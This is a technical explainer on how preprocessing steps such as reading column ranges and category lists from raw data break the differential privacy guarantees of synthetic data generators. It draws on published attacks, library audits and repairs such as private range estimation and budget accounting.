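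The privacy proof covers only step 4. The post-processing theorem would cover step 5 if that step used only the generator's output, but it also uses the bin edges, which come straight from the raw data. Step 3 is also a problem because removing Alice from the data changes the bin numbers of most other people. A value of 50, for example, falls into the fourth bin if she is in the data and into the seventh if she is not. The proof for the generator compares inputs that differ in one record, but these inputs differ in thousands.

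An attacker who also has the fitted generator does not need a revealing synthetic value, because the software has to store the bin edges for step 5. The top edge is 289, which reveals Alice's exact value as well as her presence.

### Why no ε describes this release

Let D be the dataset with Alice and D′ the dataset without her, and let S be the set of releases that contain at least one value above 146.5. Write q for the probability that M(D) lands in S. The probability that M(D′) lands in S is exactly 0, so the definition of differential privacy requires

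q ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ = δ.

The inequality no longer depends on the privacy budget ε, so the guarantee can hold only if δ is at least q. Because q is positive, the guarantee fails for every finite ε when δ = 0. The same argument works under the replacement definition if the person who replaces Alice has a value of 146.5 or less.

An attacker who knows that nobody else is above 146.5 calls Alice a member if a higher value appears in the release. This attack never calls her a member when she isn't one, so its false positive rate is 0 and its advantage is q. A low base rate does not protect her, because a higher value makes the attacker certain that she is a member even if the prior probability was one in a million. The release does not satisfy Gaussian DP for any μ either, since under Gaussian DP an attack with a false positive rate of 0 cannot identify any members.

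The size of q depends on the generator. The simplest one counts the records in each bin, adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε, sets negative counts to zero and draws 4,898 synthetic values in proportion to the resulting counts. For this generator, the table gives the probability that at least one value comes from the nine bins above 146.5. Including the bin that straddles 146.5 would raise this probability.

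| Claimed ε | Probability of a value that gives Alice away |
|---|---|
| No noise | 63% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

These probabilities are also the smallest δ the data holder could truthfully state. For a table of this size, δ should be below about 0.0002.

Lowering ε makes this leak worse because it adds more noise. Eight of the nine upper bins are empty, but noise gives about half of them a positive count. More noise makes these false counts larger, so the generator produces more synthetic values above 146.5. The noise hides how many people are in each bin, but the bins exist only because of Alice. Discarding bins with low counts would reduce the number of such values, but the guarantee would still fail unless the probability of producing them fell below δ.

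Some preprocessing does less damage. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) analyzes how far one record can shift the result of common steps, such as removing duplicates or rounding data to a few representative values, when a differentially private algorithm runs afterwards. If that shift is small, the data holder can still prove a weaker guarantee. This approach does not work for the range, because the release includes the bin edges with no noise added.

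### Categories leak in the same way

Suppose Alice is the only patient from Liechtenstein in a hospital's data. Software that builds its list of countries from the records includes Liechtenstein only if her record is there, so a single synthetic patient from Liechtenstein proves that her record was in the data. With the simple generator above, such a patient appears with a probability of 54% at ε = 1 and 50% at ε = 0.1. The proof is equally conclusive at both values of ε, and δ would have to be about one half for the guarantee to hold.

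Stadler and colleagues found both leaks while testing PrivBayes and PATE-GAN at ε = 0.1, where no attack should have an advantage above 0.05. For two of five unusual patients in a set of Texas hospital records, the advantage was above 0.9. Both programs had learned the ranges and categories from the data.

Stadler and colleagues then changed the code to get the categories and ranges from outside the training data. For the hospital data, they took the categories from the dataset's public description and the ranges from patients in a different year. Most of the unusual records were then as well protected as the guarantee promised, but a few were not. The researchers suspect either other faults in the code or a remaining connection between the outside information and the training data.

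### The Wine experiment

The 2022 finding did not show how much of the leak came from the range and how much from the rest of the program. In *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the range by changing only its source. They used a dataset of 4,898 wines with 11 numerical columns of chemical measurements. Their target was the wine farthest from all the others, which had values of 289 and 440 in two columns where the other wines reached at most 146.5 and 366.5.

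They compared three sources for the ranges:

- The program read them from the training data without noise, which is the usual practice.
- The researchers supplied them, using the range of the full dataset whether or not the target was in the training data.
- A differentially private algorithm estimated them from the training data.

They combined each source with four ways of placing 20 bins. *Uniform* bins have equal width, *quantile* bins hold equal numbers of records, *k-means* bins follow clusters of similar values, and *PrivTree* keeps splitting a bin while its noisy count is high enough. All four were differentially private given the range. Preprocessing and the generator, either PrivBayes or MST, each had ε = 1, so the whole pipeline would satisfy ε = 2 if every step were private.

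For each combination, the researchers trained 200 shadow models with the target and 200 without it. They ran Groundhog with the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of each column. They trained the classifier on half of the synthetic tables and tested it on the other half.

When the ranges were read directly from the data, the attack was nearly perfect for all eight combinations of binning method and generator, even though the binning and the generator were themselves private. When the ranges were supplied or privately estimated, the attack did no better than guessing, except with k-means bins and a supplied range. Ganev and colleagues don't explain this exception, but it may occur because a single extreme value can pull a cluster towards itself. Differential privacy also allows some leakage, and at ε = 2 it permits an AUC of up to 0.88.

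The supplied range in this experiment still ended at the target's value of 289. It revealed nothing about membership only because the researchers used the same range with and without the target in the data. If a real data holder looked up the maximum in the private data and supplied that, the range would again leak information about membership.

The researchers also repeated the test with much larger budgets. In these runs with privately estimated ranges, ε for preprocessing includes the estimate.

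| ε for preprocessing | ε for the generator | Attack on the wine outside the others' range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Near chance |
| 1 | 100 | Near chance |
| 100 | 1 | Near chance |
| 100 | 100 | Near chance |
| 1 | 1,000 | Near chance |
| 1,000 | 1 | Effective |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Effective |

*The Importance of Being Discrete*, which reports the same experiment, adds that k-means remained an exception at ε = 100.

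Finally, they attacked a wine that was far from the others but within their range in every column. The attack did about as well as guessing at every privacy budget, even when the ranges were read from the data.

### What this means for earlier attacks

If the range does not leak, Groundhog fails even against a generator with ε = 1,000, which adds almost no noise. Once the range leaks, the attack succeeds even at ε = 1. Ganev and colleagues conclude that Groundhog may be better at detecting leaked ranges than weaknesses in the generators. Its earlier successes against differentially private software that read ranges from the data are therefore weak evidence that the generators added too little noise.

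The experiment does not show that the generators are safe once the range is private. Each test used about 100 synthetic tables with the target and 100 without, so chance alone moves the AUC by about 0.04, which would hide a small leak. Groundhog's five statistics per column are also poorly suited to detecting one ordinary record. The experiment used one dataset and one attack, and Ganev and colleagues leave other attacks to future work. The model-access audit of MST used the same domain for both datasets and still measured an ε of 3.10 out of a permitted 4, so the generator leaks information that Groundhog cannot detect.

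When software reads ranges from the data and leaks them, an outlier can be exposed because noise hides rare records less well or because the outlier's value is the minimum or maximum of a range. Attack results on such software don't distinguish between these two causes.

### Four of six audited programs

Annamalai and colleagues found this fault in four programs: Smartnoise's MST, Synthcity's DPWGAN and both versions of PrivBayes. They had converted every column to categories beforehand, so the leak came from the category lists rather than from numerical ranges.

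The query attack from TAPAS detected the leak in all 16 experiments on these programs, but the distance check detected it in only 7. The distance check can miss the leak because a rare category that enters the table through Alice's record appears in one column of a few synthetic rows, and the other columns of those rows need not resemble hers. A count of rows with that category rises above zero, but the distance from Alice's full record to the nearest row barely changes.

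Giving both datasets the same domain removed the fault, but an attacker with access to the model still measured an ε of 4.62 for DataSynthesizer's PrivBayes, above the claimed 4. Annamalai and colleagues think other preprocessing steps in the program are the most likely cause.

Stadler and colleagues reported the leak in DataSynthesizer in 2022, and it was still there two years later. After the 2024 audit, Hazy's program began warning users when it learned the domain from their data. As of May 2024, the other three programs still had the fault.

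### A stopping rule that read the dataset's size

Software can read the number of records without noise, as well as ranges and categories. The DPWGAN entry to the NIST contest took its domain from an outside source. It tracks how much of the privacy budget training has used and stops when the budget runs out, but for ε below 0.7 it calculated this total from the exact number of records.

Each training step uses a random batch of records, and a given person is less likely to be in the batch if the dataset is large. Each step therefore uses less of the privacy budget in a larger dataset, so the program can run more steps before it stops. With very few records, adding one greatly changes the number of steps, which visibly changes the synthetic table.

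Annamalai and colleagues found the fault only after they had tried extreme settings as well as extreme data. With a batch size of 1, their release-only attack gave an empirical ε of 35.8 at a claimed ε of 0.1, and 34.9 at a claimed 0.4. The auditors used the formula for Gaussian noise, which returns at most about 36 with 1,000 test runs on each side, so the attack had made almost no errors, but the figures do not measure the true ε. The audit found no violation at claimed values of 1 and 4, where the program used another accounting method.

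Adding one record to a table of 100,000 people would change the number of steps by only a tiny fraction, which an attacker would struggle to notice. The violation is therefore much less dangerous in practice than a leaked range, which can expose a single person however large the table is. But the number of records is private under the addition-or-removal definition that DPWGAN uses, and the guarantee has to hold for small datasets too.

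Text generators have a similar weakness. Their guarantee covers the private documents but not the pretraining of the language model. If a private document was also in the pretraining data, noise added in later steps cannot remove what the model already learned from it. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for private text generation, warns that the "public" text used for pretraining may overlap with the private collection. In its tests, membership attacks tended to do better on datasets with more estimated overlap.

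### Six versions of PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN's protection depends on each teacher network being trained on a separate group of records. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) examined six public implementations, three of them written by some of the method's inventors, and found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs.

| Version | Ranges read from the data without noise | Other privacy faults |
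|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No separate teachers, no budget tracking, wrong noise, exact label counts in the output |
| Updated | Yes | Every teacher sees the same group of records, too little noise |
| Synthcity | Yes | Every teacher ends up seeing all the data, ε underestimated |
| Alan Turing Institute | No | No separate teachers, no budget tracking, wrong noise |
| Borealis AI | Yes | Error in the budget calculation |
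| Smartnoise | No | Error in the budget calculation |

Some of these errors are ordinary programming mistakes. The original code uses `^` for exponentiation, but in Python `^` means bitwise XOR, so the program computed the wrong noise.

The researchers audited all six versions at a claimed ε of 1, using only the synthetic data. One test used an artificial dataset of four identical records plus a very different target, and the other used real medical records with a real patient as the target. The empirical ε was far above 1 for every version in both tests. With 400 test runs on each side, the audit could measure an ε of at most about 4.7.

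The audit does not report how much of the leak came from the ranges. In the artificial dataset, the target record lay outside the range of the other records, which would expose it in the four versions that read ranges directly from the data. The Smartnoise version estimates its ranges privately, but it also leaked. The only fault the researchers found in its code overstates ε, which should make the program stop early and leak less. They suggest that the cause may be the method itself, in which case even a correct program would break the guarantee. Their reason is that PATE-GAN's privacy analysis departs from that of PATE, the technique it builds on.

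The fault involving label counts also helps explain why such leaks survive, since the leaked counts can make the synthetic data much more useful. In a credit-card dataset, only 0.17% of records carry the label that a classifier should learn to detect. A classifier trained on synthetic data from the original version scored an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. When the researchers gave the generator the exact label counts from the private data, which the privacy budget did not cover, the AUC rose to 0.876, almost the same as the 0.874 in the PATE-GAN paper.

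The team reported the faults in June 2024. By February 2025, nobody had fixed any of them, although the Synthcity and Smartnoise libraries each had more than 4,500 downloads a month.

### Does the leak harm only extreme records?

The Wine experiment partly supports the view that the range exposes only the few people at its ends. A person who is inside the range of every column, and shares every category with somebody else, does not change the domain by joining or leaving. The generator then receives neighbouring datasets, and its guarantee holds for that person.

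But many people can hold extreme values. Every numerical column has a lowest and a highest value, so in a table with 1,000 patients and 50 such columns, up to 100 people, or one in ten, can set the range of a column. Anyone who is the only person with a rare diagnosis, occupation or postcode is also exposed. Adding columns exposes more people, while adding rows protects them only if someone else has the same extreme value or rare category.

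Whether Alice is exposed also depends on everybody else's records. If the person whose value is 289 withdraws from the next release, the maximum falls to 146.5 and whoever holds that value becomes exposed. Deleting the extreme records before fitting the generator has the same effect. A data holder therefore cannot promise anyone in advance that their value will be inside the range, but a differential privacy guarantee must hold for each person whatever the other records contain.

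Other kinds of preprocessing also affect people whose values are in the middle of the range. If a program places quantile bins without noise, the bin edges are ordinary people's values or averages of them. An attacker who has the fitted generator and knows everyone else's records can calculate the edges without Alice and compare them with the generator's. Synthcity's PATE-GAN fits a statistical model to every numerical column before training, and every record influences that model. The near-chance result for the wine inside the range does not cover these cases, because the bins in that experiment were private.

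Leaks about extreme records matter because an attacker is more likely to know that someone is the oldest resident of a town or the highest earner in a company than to know a typical person's values. If the highest salary in the synthetic data is €4.8 million, colleagues who know that the chief executive is in the original data learn roughly what she earns. The unusual patients that Stadler and colleagues picked from the Texas records had very high hospital bills or unusually severe illnesses.

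## Bringing preprocessing under the privacy budget

A release has *end-to-end* differential privacy if the guarantee covers every step from the raw records to the published table. Suppose a program estimates a column's range at ε₁, places the bins at ε₂ and fits the generator at ε₃. By simple composition, the whole pipeline satisfies differential privacy at ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃. Later steps can treat the bin edges as fixed, because ε₁ and ε₂ already account for them. With fixed edges, removing Alice deletes one row and doesn't change anyone else's bin numbers, so the generator again receives neighbouring datasets. Converting bin numbers back into values is then post-processing.

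### Taking the domain from outside

The repair that uses the least privacy budget is to take the domain from a source that does not depend on the records, which uses none. A census codebook, for example, lists the permitted answers to each question before anyone fills in a form. Ganev and colleagues advise data holders to use such a source when they trust it. A codebook compiled afterwards from the codes in the data does not qualify, because a rare code may appear in it only because of one person.

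Some records will fall outside a supplied domain. The program can lower a value of 289 to a supplied maximum of 200, or put an unlisted country under "other". Both rules apply to each record separately, so neighbouring datasets stay neighbouring. The program must not stop with an error or widen the range, since either would reveal that such a record exists.

A supplied range can also be too wide. If someone supplies a range of 0 to 10,000 and the program cuts it into 20 equal bins, each bin is 500 wide, so every value up to 289 lands in the first one.

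*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) treats bounds in the same way, though it concerns classifiers, not generators. With public bounds, it can prove a guarantee for the whole pipeline, but it calls a comparison run that used the data's own minimum and maximum "not fully private".

### Estimating a range with noise

Without a trustworthy outside source, the data holder can use part of the privacy budget to estimate the range. Ganev and colleagues used an algorithm by Damien Desfontaines, which counts records in bins that double in width: 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and so on up to 2³², with the same bins for negative numbers. These 66 bins are the same for every dataset. The algorithm adds noise to each count and keeps the bins whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. The range runs from the lower edge of the lowest remaining bin to the upper edge of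 the highest.

For example, a column might have 1,000 values, with Alice's again at 289 and no other above 146.5. At ε = 0.5, the Laplace noise has scale 2 because each person is in only one bin. With a threshold of 30, noise would push any of the empty bins over the threshold in only about one run in 100,000.

| Bin | True count | Noisy count | Above 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 16 | 12 | 9.8 | No |
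| 16 to 32 | 118 | 119.3 | Yes |
| 32 to 64 | 455 | 451.6 | Yes |
| 64 to 128 | 329 | 330.9 | Yes |
| 128 to 256 | 85 | 86.7 | Yes |
| 256 to 512 | 1 (Alice) | 3.4 | No |

The estimated range is 16 to 256, so the program lowers Alice's value to 256 and raises the 12 lowest values to 16. Alice's bin would survive only if its noise exceeded 29, which happens about once in 4 million runs. Without her, the noise would have to exceed 30, which happens about once in 6.5 million runs. The ratio of these probabilities is e^0.5, the maximum the budget allows.

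The estimate is crude. If the program now cuts 16 to 256 into 20 equal bins, nine of them lie entirely above 146.5, as nine did when it read Alice's value directly. But those nine bins would now almost certainly exist without her too, so a synthetic value of 200 gives an attacker almost no evidence about whether she was in the data.

If no bin passes, the algorithm lowers the threshold until one does. This uses no additional privacy budget because it relies only on the noisy counts. The method may still fail when ε is very small, a problem that Ganev and colleagues left to future work.

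The same arithmetic may explain why Groundhog, the only attack tested in the Wine experiment, recovered only when preprocessing had an ε of 1,000. Half of that budget went to the ranges. If the program divided that half equally among the 11 columns, each range had an ε of 45 and the threshold equivalent to 30 would be 0.33, so a bin containing one person would almost always pass. At a preprocessing ε of 100, the threshold would be 3.3 and a lone outlier would pass about once in 70,000 runs.

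That result shows protection against Groundhog only. At ε = 100 the formal guarantee allows a practically perfect attack.

### Category lists

Private lists of categories also rely on a threshold, but the program does not know the possible categories in advance and can count only those it finds in the data. If Alice is the only person from Liechtenstein, the country can never appear in the list without her record, so the probability that it appears with her record must be at most δ.

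With Laplace noise, a single patient's country passes a threshold τ with probability ½·exp(−ε(τ − 1)). Setting this equal to δ gives

τ = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε.

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, τ is 22.6. Alice's country now appears once in 100,000 releases, but a country with 23 patients has only about an even chance of appearing, and most countries with fewer are left out. Supplying a public list avoids this loss where one exists, as it does for countries.

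Ponomareva and colleagues describe columns with open-ended category lists as relatively unexplored. In *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026), Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues use Gaussian noise in what they call the first principled integration of such thresholds into a synthetic data pipeline.

### Dividing the budget

In their experiments on the usefulness of the data, Ganev and colleagues gave 10% of the budget to preprocessing and 90% to the generator. They divided the 10% equally among the columns. If the program also had to estimate ranges, they split each column's share equally between the range and the bins.

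The shares get small quickly, because Alice has a value in every column and the ε used for each column adds up. For the wine data, with 11 columns and a total ε of 1, each range gets an ε of about 0.0045. The noise on each of the 66 counts then has a scale of 220 records, in a table of 4,898.

A 10/90 split is also awkward to carry out when the steps use different kinds of noise, because adding up their ε values overstates the total. The 2026 pipeline handles this with a procedure called MixCal:

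1. Pick a trial value of ρ, the zCDP parameter, which does add up across steps.
2. Give 10% of it to preprocessing and 90% to the generator, and set the noise accordingly.
3. Compute the exact ε of the combined pipeline numerically.
4. Raise or lower ρ and repeat until that ε matches the target.

Ganev and colleagues tested the pipeline with AIM-GDP, their variant of AIM, at total ε values from 0.5 to 5. The average error on pairs of columns was 0.0274, compared with 0.0216 for already binned data (0 means identical tables and 1 means no overlap). Error rose on datasets with mostly numerical columns and fell on those with mostly categorical ones. They did not search for the best budget split, so 10% is a convention and may be far from optimal.

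### Where to put the bins

After computing the range privately, the program still has to place the bins. Equal-width bins need no further budget because the range determines them. Quantile binning uses some budget to pick each edge at random, with higher probability for positions near the target rank. K-means adds noise to each cluster's size and to the sum of its values. PrivTree uses its share of the budget for the noisy counts that decide its splits.

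Equal-width bins can distort a column badly. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of capital gains in a well-known census dataset, which range from 0 to 100,000 although 91% of people have none. With 100 equal bins, all the zeros fall into the bin from 0 to 1,000, and the synthetic table may replace them with gains of around 500. Methods that choose bins from the data would usually give zero its own bin.

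Ganev and colleagues compared the four methods across six generators and three datasets. PrivTree gave the most useful data in 63% of cases and k-means in 16%. Choosing the best method and number of bins improved the results by 9% to 44% over the usual 20 equal-width bins, depending on the generator. Estimating the range privately reduced usefulness by 8% for PrivTree and about 2.5% for the other three methods. Even so, PrivTree with a private range beat the other methods with ranges read directly from the data. A data holder who switches from equal-width bins to PrivTree may therefore gain more usefulness than they lose by estimating the range privately.

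More bins describe a column in finer detail but leave fewer records in each, so the noise matters more. Ganev and colleagues suggest 2∛n/(1 + e^−ε) bins for n records, which is about 25 for the wine data at ε = 1. They describe the underlying rule as independent of the data, which is true under the replacement definition. Under addition or removal, n is itself private, so the program should use a noisy or public value of n.

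*Private Synthetic Data Generation for Continuous Data via Adaptive Binning and K-Means* (2026) applies data-dependent binning to PrivMRF, another marginal-based generator. It bins each column separately to keep the column's list of values short.

### Filling gaps, rescaling and removing duplicates

Other common preprocessing steps also let one record change many others. For some of them, *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* derives a weaker guarantee without adding noise to the preprocessing. This guarantee depends on how many records change when one person's record is replaced and how far each can move. It also requires the DP algorithm that follows to be smooth, meaning that small shifts in the records cause only small changes in its output before noise is added.

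Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have no recorded income, and the program fills the gaps with the average of the other 950. Incomes are on a scale from −1 to 1. Replacing one person shifts the average by at most 2/950, so the 50 filled-in values move by at most 0.105 in total. For a smooth algorithm with Laplace noise, ε = 1 becomes

1 + 2·50/950 ≈ 1.11.

Group privacy would treat all 50 filled-in records as changed and give ε = 51. If 900 of the 1,000 incomes were missing, the new formula would give ε = 19.

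Most generators in the attack literature do not meet the smoothness requirement. MST, AIM and PrivBayes count records in bins, and these counts are not smooth. If the average sits just below a bin edge, a tiny increase moves all 50 filled-in records into the next bin. Treating "missing" as its own category is safer for these generators because it changes no other record.

Rescaling each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 makes the guarantee much weaker. With Laplace noise, the paper multiplies ε by 1 + 4/σ³, where σ is the smallest standard deviation that any permitted dataset can have. For data between −1 and 1, σ is at most 1, so the factor is at least 5, and at σ = 0.5 it is 33. The paper calls such increases minimal because they do not grow with the size of the dataset. The guarantee also covers only the output of the DP algorithm, not the exact mean and standard deviation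 needed to convert a synthetic table back to the original units. The data holder can instead clip values to public bounds and estimate both numbers with noise.

When a program removes near-duplicates, adding Alice's record can cause it to delete everyone else's. This happens if the other records are all slightly too far apart to count as duplicates of one another, but all close enough to Alice's to count as duplicates of hers. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* cites an attack by Debenedetti and colleagues that used this weakness to raise the measured ε of a model trained with noised gradients more than fivefold.

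All these guarantees assume a limit on the data, such as at most 50 missing values. The data holder cannot check this limit directly, because the check also reads the data. The paper uses *propose-test-release*, which counts how many records would have to change before the data broke the limit, adds noise to that count, and releases nothing if the noisy count is too small. With 20 missing values and a limit of 50, 31 records would have to change. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noisy count must exceed 24.4, which it does about 98% of the time. The test's ε adds to the ε of the other steps.

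### Choosing settings by trial runs

A data holder who fits ten generators and keeps the one closest to the real data uses the real data again to make that choice. If each run has ε = 1, the ten runs have a total ε of 10 by simple composition, and choosing among them by exact comparison with the real records has no finite ε.

Researchers take this shortcut in experiments, too. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026), which proposes a way to protect outliers, tunes one setting on held-out real records. It acknowledges that the privacy budget does not cover this tuning and that a deployed version would have to fix the setting in advance or choose it with DP. It also rescales columns using the training data's mean and standard deviation, even though its scoring and synthesis steps already use the whole budget.

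Liu and Talwar's algorithm for *private selection* limits the privacy loss from trial runs. The data holder fixes an acceptance rule beforehand. In each round, the program picks a candidate at random, fits it and gives it a noisy score. Each round is ε-differentially private. The program releases the first candidate that passes and never shows the others. Let q be the probability that one round produces a particular acceptable table, and Q the probability that it produces any acceptable table. The program releases that table with probability q/Q. Removing Alice changes q and Q by a factor of at most e^ε each, so the ratio changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε). The whole procedure is therefore 2ε-differentially private, however many candidates there are.

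Israel's Ministry of Health used private selection for its 2014 birth records. The team included the data transformations, the type of generator, its settings and the evaluation in the search, which selected PrivBayes. The team also reported the results of the acceptance tests only approximately, so that they would not leak information. Ponomareva and colleagues describe one of the measures, *faithfulness*, which pairs every released record with a real one and counts how many pairs are close. Because such a check reads the raw data, it must also count against the privacy budget.

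The release's ε of 9.98 is high, but it covers steps that most published figures leave out. Ranking its privacy protection below that of a table at ε = 1 would be a mistake if the table's producer read the ranges from the data and tried 20 settings without counting either in the ε.

### What the libraries do now

Software has improved unevenly. The *dpmm* library, introduced by Mahiou, Dizche and colleagues (2025), has end-to-end DP as a stated aim. According to its page on the Python Package Index, users either supply the domain or let the library extract it with DP, and the library then bins numerical columns privately.

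In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 libraries in February 2026 and found 13 privacy violations. Their tool runs an algorithm on one dataset and records every noisy result. It then runs the algorithm on a neighbouring dataset and feeds in the same noisy results. Any other supposedly public quantity that differs between the two runs must depend on the raw data. The method needs two runs, whereas a membership inference audit needs thousands. It identifies the step where a violation occurs, but a developer still has to find the mistake in the code. To trigger leaks in the domain, the researchers added records outside the existing range.

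| Library | How it gets the domain | Other recent findings |
|---|---|---|
| dpmm | From the user, or privately from the data | AIM and PrivBayes read it from the data when called without one |
| SmartNoise | Includes private range estimation, but no support for open-ended category lists | Faults in a covariance routine and in budget tracking |
| Synthcity | Builds category lists from the data, outside the budget | Two more faults in PrivBayes, one of which can switch off the noise |
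| DataSynthesizer | Reads it from the data | Not in the 2026 audit |

The entries on category lists for SmartNoise and Synthcity come from the October 2026 pipeline paper, so Synthcity's original fault appears to have gone unfixed for more than two years after Annamalai and colleagues reported it. The latest published evidence on DataSynthesizer is from 2025, when Ganev and colleagues still listed it among the programs that read the domain directly. Cebere and colleagues gave developers 60 days to repair their software before publishing details and promised to add an account of the repairs.

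The evidence on dpmm conflicts. In April 2026, two months after the audit, Ganev, one of the library's developers, and colleagues wrote that it had no known violations. The audit's finding and their claim could both be nearly right, because the faulty line takes the largest whole number in each column, which makes sense only for data that is already binned. Calling the generator directly runs this line, but running the complete pipeline may not.

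Private preprocessing can also introduce its own errors. MOSTLY AI's engine adds noise when it estimates a numerical column's bounds and again when it looks for the column's common values. Cebere and colleagues found that each step uses ε but the engine records only one of them, so the actual ε can be twice the reported one. They also tested the libraries on infinite and missing values. A comparison with a missing value usually comes out false, so clipping can leave the value unchanged. Only Google's differential privacy library handled such inputs consistently.

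Audits do not yet cover complete pipelines either. For AIM-GDP, the October 2026 paper reported an empirical μ of 0.50 against a theoretical 0.53, using 10,000 trained models. This was the first tight audit to include AIM's data-dependent choice of marginals, which earlier audits had fixed in advance. But it tested only the generator, so it would have missed a fault in the private bins or category lists computed beforehand.
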